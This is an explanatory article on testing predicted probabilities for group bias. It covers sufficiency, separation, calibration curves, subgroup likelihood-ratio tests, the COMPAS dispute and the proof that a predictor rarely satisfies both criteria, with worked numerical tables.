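# Sufficiency and separation: testing predicted probabilities for bias between groups

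## Predicted probabilities, outcomes and groups: what an audit works with

Banks, hospitals, courts and employers use statistical models to estimate how likely a person is to default on a loan, die of a stroke or commit another offence. The model gives each person a predicted probability between 0 and 1. A bias audit compares these probabilities with what later happened and checks whether the model errs differently for one group than for another. Auditors mostly rely on two criteria. Sufficiency requires that people with the same predicted probability have the same outcome rate in every group. Separation requires that people with the same outcome have the same distribution of predicted probabilities in every group.

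The question became prominent in 2016 with a dispute over COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending that judges in Broward County, Florida, consulted when deciding whom to release before trial. ProPublica argued in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* that the score's mistakes fell more heavily on black defendants. The developer, Northpointe, later renamed Equivant, rejected the charge and maintains in its *Response to ProPublica* that the score is equally accurate for black and white defendants. The two sides had tested for different things, and the Stanford MS&E 125 course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* concludes that both did their arithmetic correctly on the same data.

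### The audit table

An auditor starts with a table that has one row per person. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023) uses five kinds of column: the predicted probability P, a yes-or-no decision derived from it, the outcome Y, the group A and the covariates X. Six invented rows illustrate this layout. The decision is "yes" for anyone whose predicted probability is 0.5 or more.

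| Person | P | Decision | Y | A | X: sex | X: age | X: prior offences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | yes | 1 | 1 | man | under 25 | over 5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | yes | 0 | 1 | man | 25 or over | 1 to 5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | no | 0 | 1 | woman | 25 or over | none |
| 4 | 0.6 | yes | 1 | 0 | man | 25 or over | 1 to 5 |
| 5 | 0.3 | no | 1 | 0 | woman | under 25 | none |
| 6 | 0.2 | no | 0 | 0 | man | 25 or over | none |

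Persons 3 and 5 both received 0.3, and only person 5 had the outcome. Neither case shows that the model was wrong, because a predicted probability describes how often the outcome occurs across many people. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) treats people with identical recorded attributes as indistinguishable to the predictor, and defines the relevant probability as the fraction of them who have the outcome. An auditor can therefore judge a prediction of 0.3 only against the outcomes of many people who received it.

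Some tools give a score instead of a probability. COMPAS scores each defendant from 1 to 10, so Boxer and colleagues converted each score into the share of all defendants with that score who reoffended. This conversion makes P correct on average for the whole population, so any remaining error is in how the predictions fit particular groups.

The outcome Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and someone has to define the event. ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets, some municipal violations and arrests for missing a court hearing. Its reporters matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75 percent of a random sample of 400 cases. Outcomes defined this way record arrests, which depend on where and whom the police patrol as well as on what people do. An audit that uses them has the same limitation,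 because it has no other record of what people did to compare the predictions with.

A is 1 for members of the protected group, the group the audit is about, and 0 for members of the comparison group. In the COMPAS data, race is recorded as the Broward County Sheriff's Office classified it. The covariates X are the other recorded attributes. Boxer and colleagues exclude from X the attribute that defines A, so the covariates include age in an audit for racial bias and race in an audit for age bias. They sort continuous attributes into a few ranges, such as "under 25" and "25 or over". A subgroup S is a set of people who share chosen values of one or more covariates, such as men aged 25 or over with one to five prior offences (persons 2 and 4 in the table).

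The decision column comes from applying a cut-off to P. COMPAS labels scores of 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high", and both ProPublica and Boxer and colleagues counted scores of 5 and above as flagged. A cut-off discards information. For example, a cut-off of 0.5 gives the same decision for a person at 0.51 and a person at 0.99. In simulations, Boxer and colleagues generally located planted biases more accurately from the probabilities than from the decisions.

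### Base rates, odds and log-odds

The base rate of a group is the share of its members for whom the outcome is 1. In the COMPAS data, Stanford MS&E 125 reports a base rate of 0.523 for 3,175 black defendants and 0.391 for 2,103 white defendants. The base rate depends only on the recorded outcomes, not on the model's predictions.

Statistical tests usually use odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4, because the event is four times as likely to happen as not. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1, and 0.2 to odds of 0.25. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

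Odds are more convenient than probabilities for adjusting a prediction by a constant factor. Doubling a probability of 0.8 gives 1.6, which is not a probability, but doubling its odds from 4 to 8 gives a probability of about 0.89. In general, multiplying the odds of p by a positive factor q gives the adjusted probability qp/(1 − p + qp), which is always between 0 and 1.

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They range from minus infinity to plus infinity and are zero at a probability of 0.5. Probabilities equally far above and below 0.5 have log-odds of equal size and opposite sign, so 0.8 has log-odds of 1.39 and 0.2 has −1.39. Multiplying the odds by q adds log q to the log-odds.

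### Calibration curves

A model is calibrated if, among people given probability p, a share p have the outcome. The usual way to show this is a calibration curve. scikit-learn, a widely used software library, draws one by sorting people into bins by their predictions, then plotting the average prediction in each bin on the horizontal axis and the share who had the outcome on the vertical axis. If 200 people have predictions between 0.2 and 0.3, averaging 0.25, and 60 of them have the outcome, their point is at 0.25 on the horizontal axis and 0.30 on the vertical. For a perfectly calibrated model, every point would be on the diagonal. Points are above the diagonal where the model's predictions were too low on average, and below it where they were too high.

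To compare groups, an auditor draws one curve for each. The number of bins matters because wide bins can average away an error that affects only part of the range, while narrow bins hold few people, so their points vary a lot by chance.

A good calibration curve for the whole population does not guarantee calibration within its subgroups, as the textbook chapter *Classification* notes.

### Independence and conditional independence

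Two variables are independent if knowing one of them tells you nothing about the other. Statisticians write Y ⊥ A for "the outcome is independent of the group". With Pr standing for the probability of an event, to keep it apart from the prediction P, this means

Pr(Y = 1 | A = 1) = Pr(Y = 1 | A = 0),

where the upright bar reads "given". The two sides are the two base rates, so here independence is just equality of base rates.

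Two variables are conditionally independent if they are independent among people who share the same value of a third variable. An invented example shows why one kind of independence can hold without the other. The entries give the number of people who had the outcome.

| | Over five prior offences | No prior offences | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
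| Comparison group | 30 of 50 | 30 of 150 | 60 of 200 |

The base rates are 0.40 and 0.30, so outcome and group are not independent. But the rate is 0.60 in both groups among people with over five prior offences, and 0.20 in both among people with none. Once you know somebody's record, knowing their group doesn't help you predict the outcome. This is written Y ⊥ A | X, which means that Pr(Y = 1 | X = x, A = 1) equals Pr(Y = 1 | X = x, A = 0) for every value x of the covariate. The base rates differ only because a larger share of the protected group has long records.

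Sufficiency and separation are both statements of this form, and they differ in which variable stands after the bar.

### A worked test

Real data rarely match predictions exactly, so an auditor needs a way to tell model error from chance. Suppose a model gives each of 100 people a predicted probability of 0.3, which implies that about 30 will have the outcome, but 40 do. The auditor then has to judge whether chance could plausibly explain the ten extra cases.

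The null hypothesis, which the auditor tries to reject, is that the predictions are right, so each person's true odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The alternative is that the true odds are q times as high for all 100 people, for some q greater than 1. Zhang and Neill (2016) frame their test this way in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, treating each person's outcome as an independent draw.

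The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it assigns to the data that actually turned up. Under the null hypothesis, a particular pattern of 40 people with the outcome and 60 without has probability 0.3⁴⁰ × 0.7⁶⁰. Under the alternative the auditor is free to choose q, and takes the value that makes the data most likely. That value raises everyone's probability from 0.3 to 0.4, the observed rate, and so q is (0.4/0.6) ÷ (0.3/0.7), about 1.56. The likelihood ratio compares the two hypotheses:

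(0.4/0.3)⁴⁰ × (0.6/0.7)⁶⁰ ≈ 9.6.

The data are 9.6 times as probable under the adjusted predictions as under the original ones. It is easier to add logarithms than to multiply many small numbers, so the usual statistic is the log-likelihood ratio, here about 2.26. When people have different predicted probabilities, Zhang and Neill compute it for a subgroup S as

score(S) = max over q of [ log q × Σ yᵢ − Σ log(1 − pᵢ + q pᵢ) ],

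where both sums run over the members of the subgroup. Putting in 40 outcomes, 100 people and a constant prediction of 0.3 returns the same 2.26.

The ratio of 9.6 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the auditor picked q after seeing the outcomes. The alternative can therefore never fit worse than the null hypothesis, and luck alone will often produce a positive score. The p-value corrects for this. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* defines it as the probability of data at least as extreme as those obtained, assuming that the null hypothesis and its associated model are true. If each of 100 people has a probability of 0.3, then 40 or more will have the outcome about 2.1 percent of the time, which gives a p-value of 0.021. An auditor who would have been equally concerned by a shortfall has to count very low totals too, which gives 0.037. Both values are below 0.05, the conventional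 threshold for calling a result statistically significant.

A p-value of 0.021 measures how poorly the data fit the tested hypothesis. People often misread it as a 2.1 percent chance that the predictions are right. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that the p-value is calculated by assuming the hypothesis is true, so it cannot also be the probability that the hypothesis is true.

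Whether an audit detects an error depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the error. If the model had given 0.3 to only ten people and four had the outcome, the observed rate would again be 0.4 and the best q again 1.56. But the log-likelihood ratio would fall to 0.23 and the p-value would rise to 0.35, so the audit would not detect the error it found with 100 people.

### The auditor's question, and what averages hide

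The auditor asks whether the predictions err differently for the protected group than for the comparison group and, if so, in which subgroup.

An audit for bias between groups has to compare them. A model might predict too high for men over 25 by the same amount in both groups, which is a calibration error worth fixing but not a difference between the groups. Zhang and Neill's method looks for the subgroup whose predictions fit its own outcomes worst. Boxer and colleagues instead compare each subgroup of the protected group with the matching subgroup of the comparison group, such as black women with women who are not black. Their null hypothesis is a conditional independence in which the covariates are among the variables held fixed.

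Audits need to search for subgroups because errors in opposite directions cancel out. *Same Hospital, Different Outcome* gives a small example involving whole groups. The researchers fitted one model of in-hospital death to 487 stroke patients in northern Israel, using age, sex, stroke severity and a blood marker of inflammation, but not population group. The model predicted 41 deaths across all the patients, and 41 occurred. But it predicted 25.4 deaths among Jewish patients, where there were 31, and 15.6 among Arab patients, where there were 10. The evidence is weak because there were so few deaths. Each group's confidence interval includes perfect agreement between predicted and actual deaths, and the test for a difference between the groups gives a p-value of 0.048, just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

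Errors can cancel just as easily within a single group. If a protected group contains 100 men and 100 women, all with a predicted probability of 0.4, the model predicts that 80 of them will have the outcome. If 50 of the men and 30 of the women have it, the total matches the prediction and the group's point on the calibration curve is on the diagonal, but the predictions are ten percentage points too low for the men and ten too high for the women. Boxer and colleagues found such a case in the COMPAS data, where predictions looked well calibrated between older and younger defendants but were not well calibrated for older men with at most five prior offences.

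An error can also be hidden in a group's overall rate because it affects few people, even when no opposite error cancels it. Suppose a model predicts 0.4 for everyone in a group of 1,000, and is right except for a subgroup of 20 whose true rate is 0.7. The rate for the whole group rises from 0.400 to 0.406, which is well within chance variation for a group of that size. In the subgroup, 14 people would have the outcome, compared with the eight the model predicts, and a test on those 20 alone would give a p-value of about 0.006.

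An auditor who knew in advance to look at those 20 people would have little difficulty, but usually nobody knows where to look. According to *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (2023), common practice is to check calibration in only a few predefined subgroups because there are so many possible ones. Zhang and Neill calculate that four covariates with five values each define about a million subgroups, and that a fifth covariate raises the count to tens of millions.

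## What sufficiency and separation each require

Sufficiency and separation use the same three columns of the audit table: the predicted probability P, the outcome Y and the group A. An auditor checks sufficiency by holding P fixed and separation by holding Y fixed.

### Sufficiency

Sufficiency is the statement Y ⊥ A | P. For every value p that people in both groups receive,

Pr(Y = 1 | P = p, A = 1) = Pr(Y = 1 | P = p, A = 0).

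Sufficiency requires that people with the same predicted probability have the same outcome rate in both groups. For example, among defendants with a prediction of 0.8, the outcome must be equally common in each group. The prediction is sufficient in the sense that, once you know it, also knowing the person's group doesn't help you guess the outcome.

Sufficiency applies only to predicted values that occur in both groups, so some poor predictors satisfy it. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) describes one that gives each person the base rate of their own group. If the base rates are 0.50 and 0.35, everyone in one group receives 0.50 and everyone in the other receives 0.35. Because the groups share no value, the predictor satisfies sufficiency even though it uses nothing about a person except their group.

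### Separation

Separation is the statement P ⊥ A | Y. For every value p and for both outcomes y,

Pr(P = p | Y = y, A = 1) = Pr(P = p | Y = y, A = 0).

Separation requires that people with the same outcome have the same distribution of predicted probabilities in both groups. A defendant who did not reoffend could ask whether they were as likely to get a high prediction as someone in the other group who also did not reoffend. Nobody can ask this when the prediction is made, because it depends on what the defendant does afterwards.

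Separation doesn't guarantee useful predictions either. A model that gives everyone 0.4 satisfies it, since its predictions don't differ between groups. The same model violates sufficiency if the base rates differ, because people given 0.4 then have different outcome rates in the protected and comparison groups.

### An example with two predicted values

Suppose a model gives everyone either 0.8 or 0.2 and is calibrated in both groups, each of which has 1,000 members. It gives 0.8 to 500 people in the protected group and 250 in the comparison group. Calibration then determines all the other numbers.

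| | Received 0.8 | Received 0.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group, had the outcome | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Protected group, did not | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Comparison group, had the outcome | 200 | 150 | 350 |
| Comparison group, did not | 50 | 600 | 650 |

The base rate is 0.50 in the protected group and 0.35 in the comparison group. Sufficiency holds exactly, because people who received the same prediction had the outcome at the same rate in both groups. Of those who received 0.8, 400 of 500 in the protected group and 200 of 250 in the comparison group had the outcome, which is 80 percent in each. Of those who received 0.2, 100 of 500 and 150 of 750 did, which is 20 percent in each.

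To check separation, read across the rows. Among people who had the outcome, 80 percent of the protected group received the higher prediction (400 of 500), but only 57 percent of the comparison group did (200 of 350). Their average predictions are

(400 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.2) / 500 = 0.68 and (200 × 0.8 + 150 × 0.2) / 350 ≈ 0.54.

Among people who did not have the outcome, 20 percent of the protected group and about 8 percent of the comparison group received 0.8. The averages are

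(100 × 0.8 + 400 × 0.2) / 500 = 0.32 and (50 × 0.8 + 600 × 0.2) / 650 ≈ 0.25.

Separation fails for both outcomes because members of the protected group received higher predictions on average than members of the comparison group with the same outcome. Yet the model was perfectly calibrated in both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this kind of conflict is unavoidable when base rates differ, outside a few special cases.

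In *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, Benger and Ligett define measures of how far predictions violate each criterion, with zero meaning that the criterion holds exactly. For separation, they compare each group's distribution of predictions with the distribution for everyone who had the same outcome, and average the differences over the whole population. Among all 850 people with the outcome, 70.6 percent received a prediction of 0.8. The protected group is 9.4 percentage points above that share and the comparison group is 13.4 points below it. Among the 1,150 people without the outcome, the gaps are 7.0 and 5.4 points. Weighted by the number of people in each row, the average is about 8.2 points, or 0.082. The corresponding figure for sufficiency is zero. Because the measure is an average, a small group contributes little to it, which Benger and Ligett acknowledge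 as a drawback.

### Equal predictions across whole groups

People often confuse both criteria with a simpler one, independence, which requires P ⊥ A:

Pr(P = p | A = 1) = Pr(P = p | A = 0) for every p.

Independence requires the two groups to have the same distribution of predictions, whatever their members go on to do. A weaker form requires only the same average prediction. For yes-or-no decisions, independence means the model selects the same share of each group, which is usually called demographic parity or statistical parity.

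The formula for independence does not include the outcome, so an auditor could check it before the outcomes are known. In the two-value example, independence fails because the average predictions are 0.50 and 0.35, which are also the groups' base rates. Canetti and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated in a group, its average prediction there always equals the group's base rate. A model calibrated in both groups can therefore have equal average predictions only if the base rates are equal.

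Independence can also hold when a decision-maker treats the groups very differently. *Classification* gives the example of a company that hires the same share of applicants from two groups but selects carefully in one and carelessly in the other. More of the people hired carelessly will be unsuited to the job, and their group will later seem to have performed worse. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers independence well suited to employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for proportional selection, but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

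### How sufficiency differs from calibration within groups

Calibration within groups requires that, in each group, a share p of the people with prediction p have the outcome. Sufficiency requires only that this share be the same in both groups, even if it differs from p.

Suppose that in both groups, 60 percent of the people who receive a prediction of 0.8 have the outcome, as do 10 percent of those who receive 0.2. The predictions are too high, so the model is not calibrated in either group. It still satisfies sufficiency, because people who receive the same prediction have the same outcome rate in both groups. Calibration within groups always implies sufficiency, because if the outcome rate among people who receive a prediction of p is p in each group, the two groups' rates are equal.

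*Classification* proves that any score that satisfies sufficiency can be calibrated within groups by replacing each value with the outcome rate for that value. Here, 0.8 becomes 0.6 and 0.2 becomes 0.1. The same conversion works for both groups because they have the same outcome rate at each score.

A COMPAS score of 7 is not a probability, so it cannot be calibrated until someone converts it to one, but an auditor can still test for sufficiency by checking whether defendants with the same score reoffend at the same rate in each group. Chouldechova calls a score "well-calibrated" when it meets the condition that defines sufficiency, so calling COMPAS well calibrated across races may not imply that its values are correct as probabilities. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) avoid this ambiguity in *The Pokémon Theorem* by writing f(s) for the outcome rate that both groups share at score s. Calibration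 is the special case in which f(s) = s.

An auditor looking for bias between groups can disregard an error that both groups share, but the error still matters to a judge. If a predicted probability of 0.8 is too high for both groups, a judge who takes it at face value will overestimate the risk posed by every defendant who receives it.

### How separation differs from balance

Separation compares whole distributions of predictions, while balance compares only their averages. Kleinberg and colleagues define two forms. Balance for the positive class requires the same average prediction in both groups among people who have the outcome. Balance for the negative class requires the same among people who do not. With E standing for an average, the two conditions are

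E[P | Y = 1, A = 1] = E[P | Y = 1, A = 0] and E[P | Y = 0, A = 1] = E[P | Y = 0, A = 0].

Identical distributions have identical averages, so separation implies both forms of balance. Balance doesn't imply separation, as the blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* notes in a correction credited to the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. For example, suppose that among 100 people from each group who did not have the outcome, everyone in the comparison group received 0.3, while in the protected group 50 received 0.1 and 50 received 0.5. Both averages are 0.3, so balance for the negative class holds. But if a court detains everyone at 0.4 or above, it detains 50 of these people from the protected group and none from the comparison group.

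An auditor who finds unequal averages can therefore conclude that separation fails, but equal averages are not enough to show that it holds. The two-value example is an exception because, when only two predictions are possible, the average determines the share of people who received each, so balance and separation are equivalent.

Balance also depends on the scale of the predictions. If someone relabels 0.5 as 0.8 in the detention example, the protected group's average rises to 0.45 while the comparison group's stays at 0.3, so balance no longer holds. Relabeling doesn't affect separation as long as different values get different labels, because people who shared a value before still share one. An auditor could therefore find that COMPAS scores are balanced on the 1 to 10 scale but not after conversion to probabilities, or the reverse.

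### Yes-or-no decisions

When a cut-off turns predictions into decisions, each criterion requires two rates to match between groups. Separation requires equal false positive and false negative rates, and sufficiency requires equal positive and negative predictive values. The table gives these rates for the two-value example, with a model that flags everyone whose predicted probability is 0.8.

| Criterion | Rate | Definition | Protected group | Comparison group |
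|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | False positive rate | Share flagged, among people without the outcome | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Separation | False negative rate | Share not flagged, among people with the outcome | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Sufficiency | Positive predictive value | Share with the outcome, among flagged people | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Sufficiency | False omission rate | Share with the outcome, among people not flagged | 0.20 | 0.20 |

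In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica compared false positive and false negative rates, while Northpointe compared predictive values. Other authors call equal error rates "equalized odds" or "error rate balance", and equal predictive values "predictive parity".

An auditor can also examine one error rate at a time. The false positive rate involves only people without the outcome, so it suits a question about defendants who were detained and would not have reoffended. Whether false positives or false negatives do the harm depends on which outcome is being predicted. A creditworthy applicant whom the bank turns away is a false negative if the outcome is repayment, but a false positive if it is default.

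Separation of the underlying probabilities is a much stronger condition than equal error rates at one cut-off. Matsui Smola and Smola explain that it corresponds to equal error rates at every cut-off. Nine cut-offs are enough to establish separation for a score with ten values, but they prove that no finite number of cut-offs is enough when the score can take infinitely many values.

*Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* gives an example where the difference between sufficiency and separation matters. Two groups have 50 members each, and 40 people in the first group and 10 in the second have the outcome. A model flags everyone who has the outcome, plus 2 of the 10 others in the first group and 8 of the 40 others in the second. Both groups have a false negative rate of zero and a false positive rate of 0.20, so the decisions satisfy separation.

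The model can give calibrated probabilities that match these decisions by assigning 40/42, or about 0.95, to flagged people in the first group, 10/18, or about 0.56, to flagged people in the second, and 0 to everyone else. These probabilities violate separation, because people with the outcome receive 0.95 in one group and 0.56 in the other. A cut-off of 0.5 reproduces the equal error rates, but a cut-off of 0.6 would flag nobody in the second group. The probabilities satisfy sufficiency, but the decisions at the 0.5 cut-off do not, because their positive predictive values are also 0.95 in the first group and 0.56 in the second.

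### Why a cut-off can break sufficiency

That last result is typical. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, emphasise that applying one cut-off to both groups generally produces unequal predictive values, even when the probabilities are perfectly calibrated in each group. This includes cases where every prediction equals the true probability for a person with those attributes. By contrast, a model that satisfies independence or separation before the cut-off still satisfies it afterwards, because if two groups have the same distribution of predictions, the same share of each lies above any cut-off.

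Canetti and colleagues had already identified the reason. When predictions are calibrated, the positive predictive value in a group equals the average prediction among its flagged members, those above the cut-off. That average depends on how many of them are just above the cut-off and how many are far above it, so it can differ between groups even when a given prediction means the same in both.

Everyone flagged in the two-value example has the same prediction, so the example doesn't show the problem. Chouldechova points out that a score with only two values has equal predictive values between the groups if it satisfies sufficiency. With a third value, they can differ. Suppose a calibrated model gives predictions of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, again to 1,000 people in each group.

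| | Received 0.8 | Received 0.6 | Received 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Comparison group | 100 | 300 | 600 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the model flags 500 people in the protected group, of whom 320 + 60 = 380 have the outcome, a positive predictive value of 0.76. It flags 400 in the comparison group, of whom 80 + 180 = 260 have the outcome, a positive predictive value of 0.65. An auditor who saw only the decisions would correctly conclude that flagged people are more likely to have the outcome if they are in the protected group, even though people with the same predicted probability are equally likely to have it in either group.

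Raising the cut-off to 0.7 makes the positive predictive values equal, at 0.80, because the model then flags only people at the top value. Canetti and colleagues show that flagging only these people always equalizes the positive predictive values when both groups receive the top value, and that for some calibrated models no other shared cut-off does. But it shifts the discrepancy to people below the cut-off. In the protected group, 160 of the 600 people not flagged have the outcome (0.27), versus 300 of 900 in the comparison group (0.33).

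To keep both predictive values equal, a decision-maker usually has to apply different rules to the two groups and may have to decide some cases at random. Benger and Ligett give a method for finding the most accurate rule of this kind. For COMPAS, the resulting rule is very close to flagging white defendants at scores of 7 or more and all other defendants at 6 or more. Its accuracy is 0.677, compared with 0.681 for the best rule without the constraint. The plain-language summary of *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* says that in lending, people approved for a loan should repay at similar rates in every group, and so should people who were rejected.

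Equalizing predictive values through cut-offs can mean applying a stricter rule to one group. In the COMPAS result, the non-white group gets the stricter rule, and a score of 6 is enough to be flagged. The three-value example is similar. The protected group has more people at the top value, so the average among its flagged members is higher, and one way to lower it is to flag more members with lower predictions. Canetti and colleagues warn that equalizing predictive values this way may have undesirable social consequences.

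### Comparing people who share other attributes

Both criteria have a version that also holds the covariates X fixed. Boxer and colleagues build their audits on these versions:

- Conditional sufficiency, Y ⊥ A | P, X: among people with the same prediction and the same covariates, the outcome rate is the same in both groups.
- Conditional separation, P ⊥ A | Y, X: among people with the same outcome and the same covariates, the distribution of predictions is the same in both groups.

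For probabilities, their separation audit compares averages, so it checks balance among people with the same covariates and not the full distribution.

The defendant's questions become narrower. A man of 30 with no prior offences would ask whether a prediction of 0.8 means the same for him as for a man of the same age and record in the other group, rather than whether it means the same for the two groups overall. It can mean the same for the groups overall but not for these two men, or the reverse.

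In the earlier example of prior offences, more of the protected group had long records, but in both groups the outcome rate was 0.60 for people with long records and 0.20 for people with none. Suppose a model ignores these records and predicts 0.35, the overall outcome rate, for everyone. Sufficiency fails, because the outcome rate at that prediction is 0.40 in the protected group and 0.30 in the comparison group. Conditional sufficiency holds, because people with the same record have the same outcome rate in both groups. The unconditional test therefore detects that the predictions are too low for the protected group and too high for the comparison group, but the conditional test does not, because prior offences account for the whole difference in outcome rates between the groups.

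If the model uses the records and predicts 0.6 and 0.2, sufficiency holds with or without the covariate. Separation fails, because 60 of the 80 people with the outcome in the protected group receive 0.6, compared with 30 of 60 in the comparison group. Conditional separation holds, but only because everyone with the same record receives the same prediction. It cannot fail when the covariates fully determine the prediction, so an auditor learns nothing by checking it in such cases. Checking it is informative for COMPAS, because defendants who match on a few recorded attributes can still receive different scores. COMPAS draws on up to 137 questionnaire variables, according to a critique that Boxer and colleagues cite.

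Conversely, sufficiency can hold while conditional sufficiency fails, because errors within a group can cancel out. In the earlier example where everyone received a prediction of 0.4, the outcome rate in the protected group was 0.5 for men and 0.3 for women. If the rate is 0.4 for both sexes in the comparison group, sufficiency holds, but conditional sufficiency fails for both men and women. Adding covariates can therefore make a criterion either harder or easier to satisfy.

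In real data, covariates often account for part of a difference between groups. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a COMPAS score above 4 were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the ratio fell to 1.72 and remained statistically significant. The first ratio measures the overall difference between the two groups, while the adjusted ratio measures what remains between defendants who are similar in those four respects. The adjusted ratio assumes that race multiplies the odds by the same factor for all of them, so it cannot show whether the difference is concentrated in a particular subgroup.

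Whether 1.72 is the better measure of bias depends on whether the four covariates the auditor chose are legitimate reasons for a higher score. *Classification* warns against controlling for the mechanism by which a decision-maker discriminates. If an employer excludes a group by demanding more education than a job needs, comparing applicants with equal education will show no difference between the groups.

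## Why a predictor rarely satisfies both

The calibrated model that gave everyone 0.8 or 0.2 met sufficiency and failed separation. A different model could have met separation, but it would then have failed sufficiency. When two groups have different base rates, only a model that predicts every outcome perfectly can meet both.

### The theorem and its proof

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated within both groups and meets both forms of balance, then either the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts 1 for everyone who has the outcome and 0 for everyone else.

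The proof needs only averages. For one group, let b be the base rate, x the average prediction among people with the outcome, and y the average among people without it. The average prediction for the whole group is bx + (1 − b)y. In a calibrated model this equals the base rate, so

bx + (1 − b)y = b.

Rearranging gives (1 − b)y = b(1 − x), and if x is less than 1, dividing gives

y/(1 − x) = b/(1 − b).

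The right-hand side is the group's base odds, the odds corresponding to its base rate. Balance makes x and y, and therefore the left-hand side, the same in both groups, so the groups must have equal base odds and thus equal base rates. The only exception is x = 1, where the division is impossible. The first equation then gives y = 0, and predictions are perfect.

In the two-value example, the protected group has a base rate of 0.5, and its average prediction is 0.68 for people who have the outcome and 0.32 for those who don't. The comparison group has a base rate of 0.35. If its averages were also 0.68 and 0.32, its overall average prediction would be 0.35 × 0.68 + 0.65 × 0.32 = 0.446. Calibration requires that average to equal the base rate of 0.35, so the model could not be calibrated for this group.

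The argument applies however the predictions were made, whether by a statistical model or by a judge who estimates each defendant's risk unaided. The proof also doesn't require full calibration. Matsui Smola and Smola show, building on work by Stewart and colleagues, that the same conclusion follows if the average prediction misses the base rate by the same amount in both groups. The same conflict therefore arises for a model whose predictions are five percentage points too high for everyone.

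The theorem also covers scores that are not probabilities, such as COMPAS scores. Replacing each score with the outcome rate among people who received it turns sufficiency into calibration and preserves separation. When base rates differ between groups, a score can therefore meet both criteria only if the outcome rate is 0 or 1 at every score value.

Equal base rates make it possible to meet both criteria but do not guarantee it. Suppose half of each group has the outcome, and a calibrated model gives 0.8 or 0.2 to members of one group but 0.5 to everyone in the other. The average prediction for people with the outcome is then 0.68 in the first group and 0.50 in the second. Separation fails because only in the first group do predictions differ, on average, between people with and without the outcome.

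The conflict arises when both criteria apply to the same quantity. *Classification* notes that the incompatibility result does not rule out a model whose score satisfies sufficiency while the decisions derived from it satisfy separation. The earlier example with two groups of 50 was such a case, with calibrated probabilities and equal error rates at a cut-off of 0.5.

### How large the imbalance must be

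An auditor never expects exact equality, so it matters how close a model can come to meeting both criteria. Matsui Smola and Smola derive an exact relation. Writing 1 for the protected group and 0 for the comparison group, a calibrated model always satisfies

(b₁ − b₀)(1 − x₁ + y₁) = b₀(x₁ − x₀) + (1 − b₀)(y₁ − y₀).

The left-hand side multiplies the gap in base rates by a measure of the model's inaccuracy in the protected group. This measure is 0 for perfect predictions and 1 if people with and without the outcome have the same average prediction. The right-hand side is a weighted average of the two imbalances between the groups. In the two-value example, the left-hand side is 0.15 × 0.64 = 0.096. Any other calibrated model with the same inaccuracy and base rates would have the same weighted imbalance, whichever covariates it used.

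Suppose an auditor tolerates a difference of 0.02 between the groups in each average. With a base-rate gap of 0.15, the inaccuracy could then be at most 0.02/0.15, or about 0.13. The average predicted probability would have to be at least 0.87 higher for people with the outcome than for people without it, but in the example it is only 0.36 higher. If the base rates differed by only 0.02, the tolerance would not restrict accuracy at all. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that if a model approximately meets calibration and both forms of balance, either its predictions are approximately perfect or the groups' base rates are approximately equal.

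### The same conflict in odds

The first proof started from calibration. A second one starts from separation and shows what happens at each predicted value. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the outcome among members of group a who received prediction p are

By Bayes' rule, the odds that Y = 1 for members of group a who receive the prediction p are [Pr(P = p | Y = 1, A = a) / Pr(P = p | Y = 0, A = a)] × bₐ/(1 − bₐ), where bₐ is the group's base rate, Pr(Y = 1 | A = a), and lies strictly between 0 and 1. Separation requires the ratio in brackets to be the same in every group, and sufficiency requires the odds to be the same. If base rates differ, both can hold only if the ratio is zero or infinite for every prediction the model makes. The predictor would then never give the same prediction to someone with Y = 1 and someone with Y = 0, and few real predictors distinguish the outcomes that well.

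The ratio in square brackets is how often people with the outcome receive p, divided by how often people without it do. Separation makes this ratio the same in both groups, so the odds of the outcome among people who receive p must differ between the groups by the ratio of their base odds.

We can illustrate this by keeping the protected group's predictions from the two-value example and changing the comparison group's so that separation holds. In the protected group, 80 percent of people with the outcome and 20 percent of people without it received a prediction of 0.8. Applying the same percentages to the comparison group gives this table.

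| Comparison group | Received 0.8 | Received 0.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the outcome | 280 | 70 | 350 |
| Did not | 130 | 520 | 650 |
| Total | 410 | 590 | 1,000 |

At a prediction of 0.8, the outcome rate is now 280/410, or 0.683, in the comparison group and 0.8 in the protected group. At a prediction of 0.2, the rates are 70/590, or 0.119, and 0.2. The odds are 280/130 in the comparison group and 4 in the protected group at the higher prediction, and 70/520 and 1/4 at the lower. Although the gap in probability differs between the two predictions, the comparison group's odds are 7/13 of the protected group's at both, which is the ratio of the groups' base odds.

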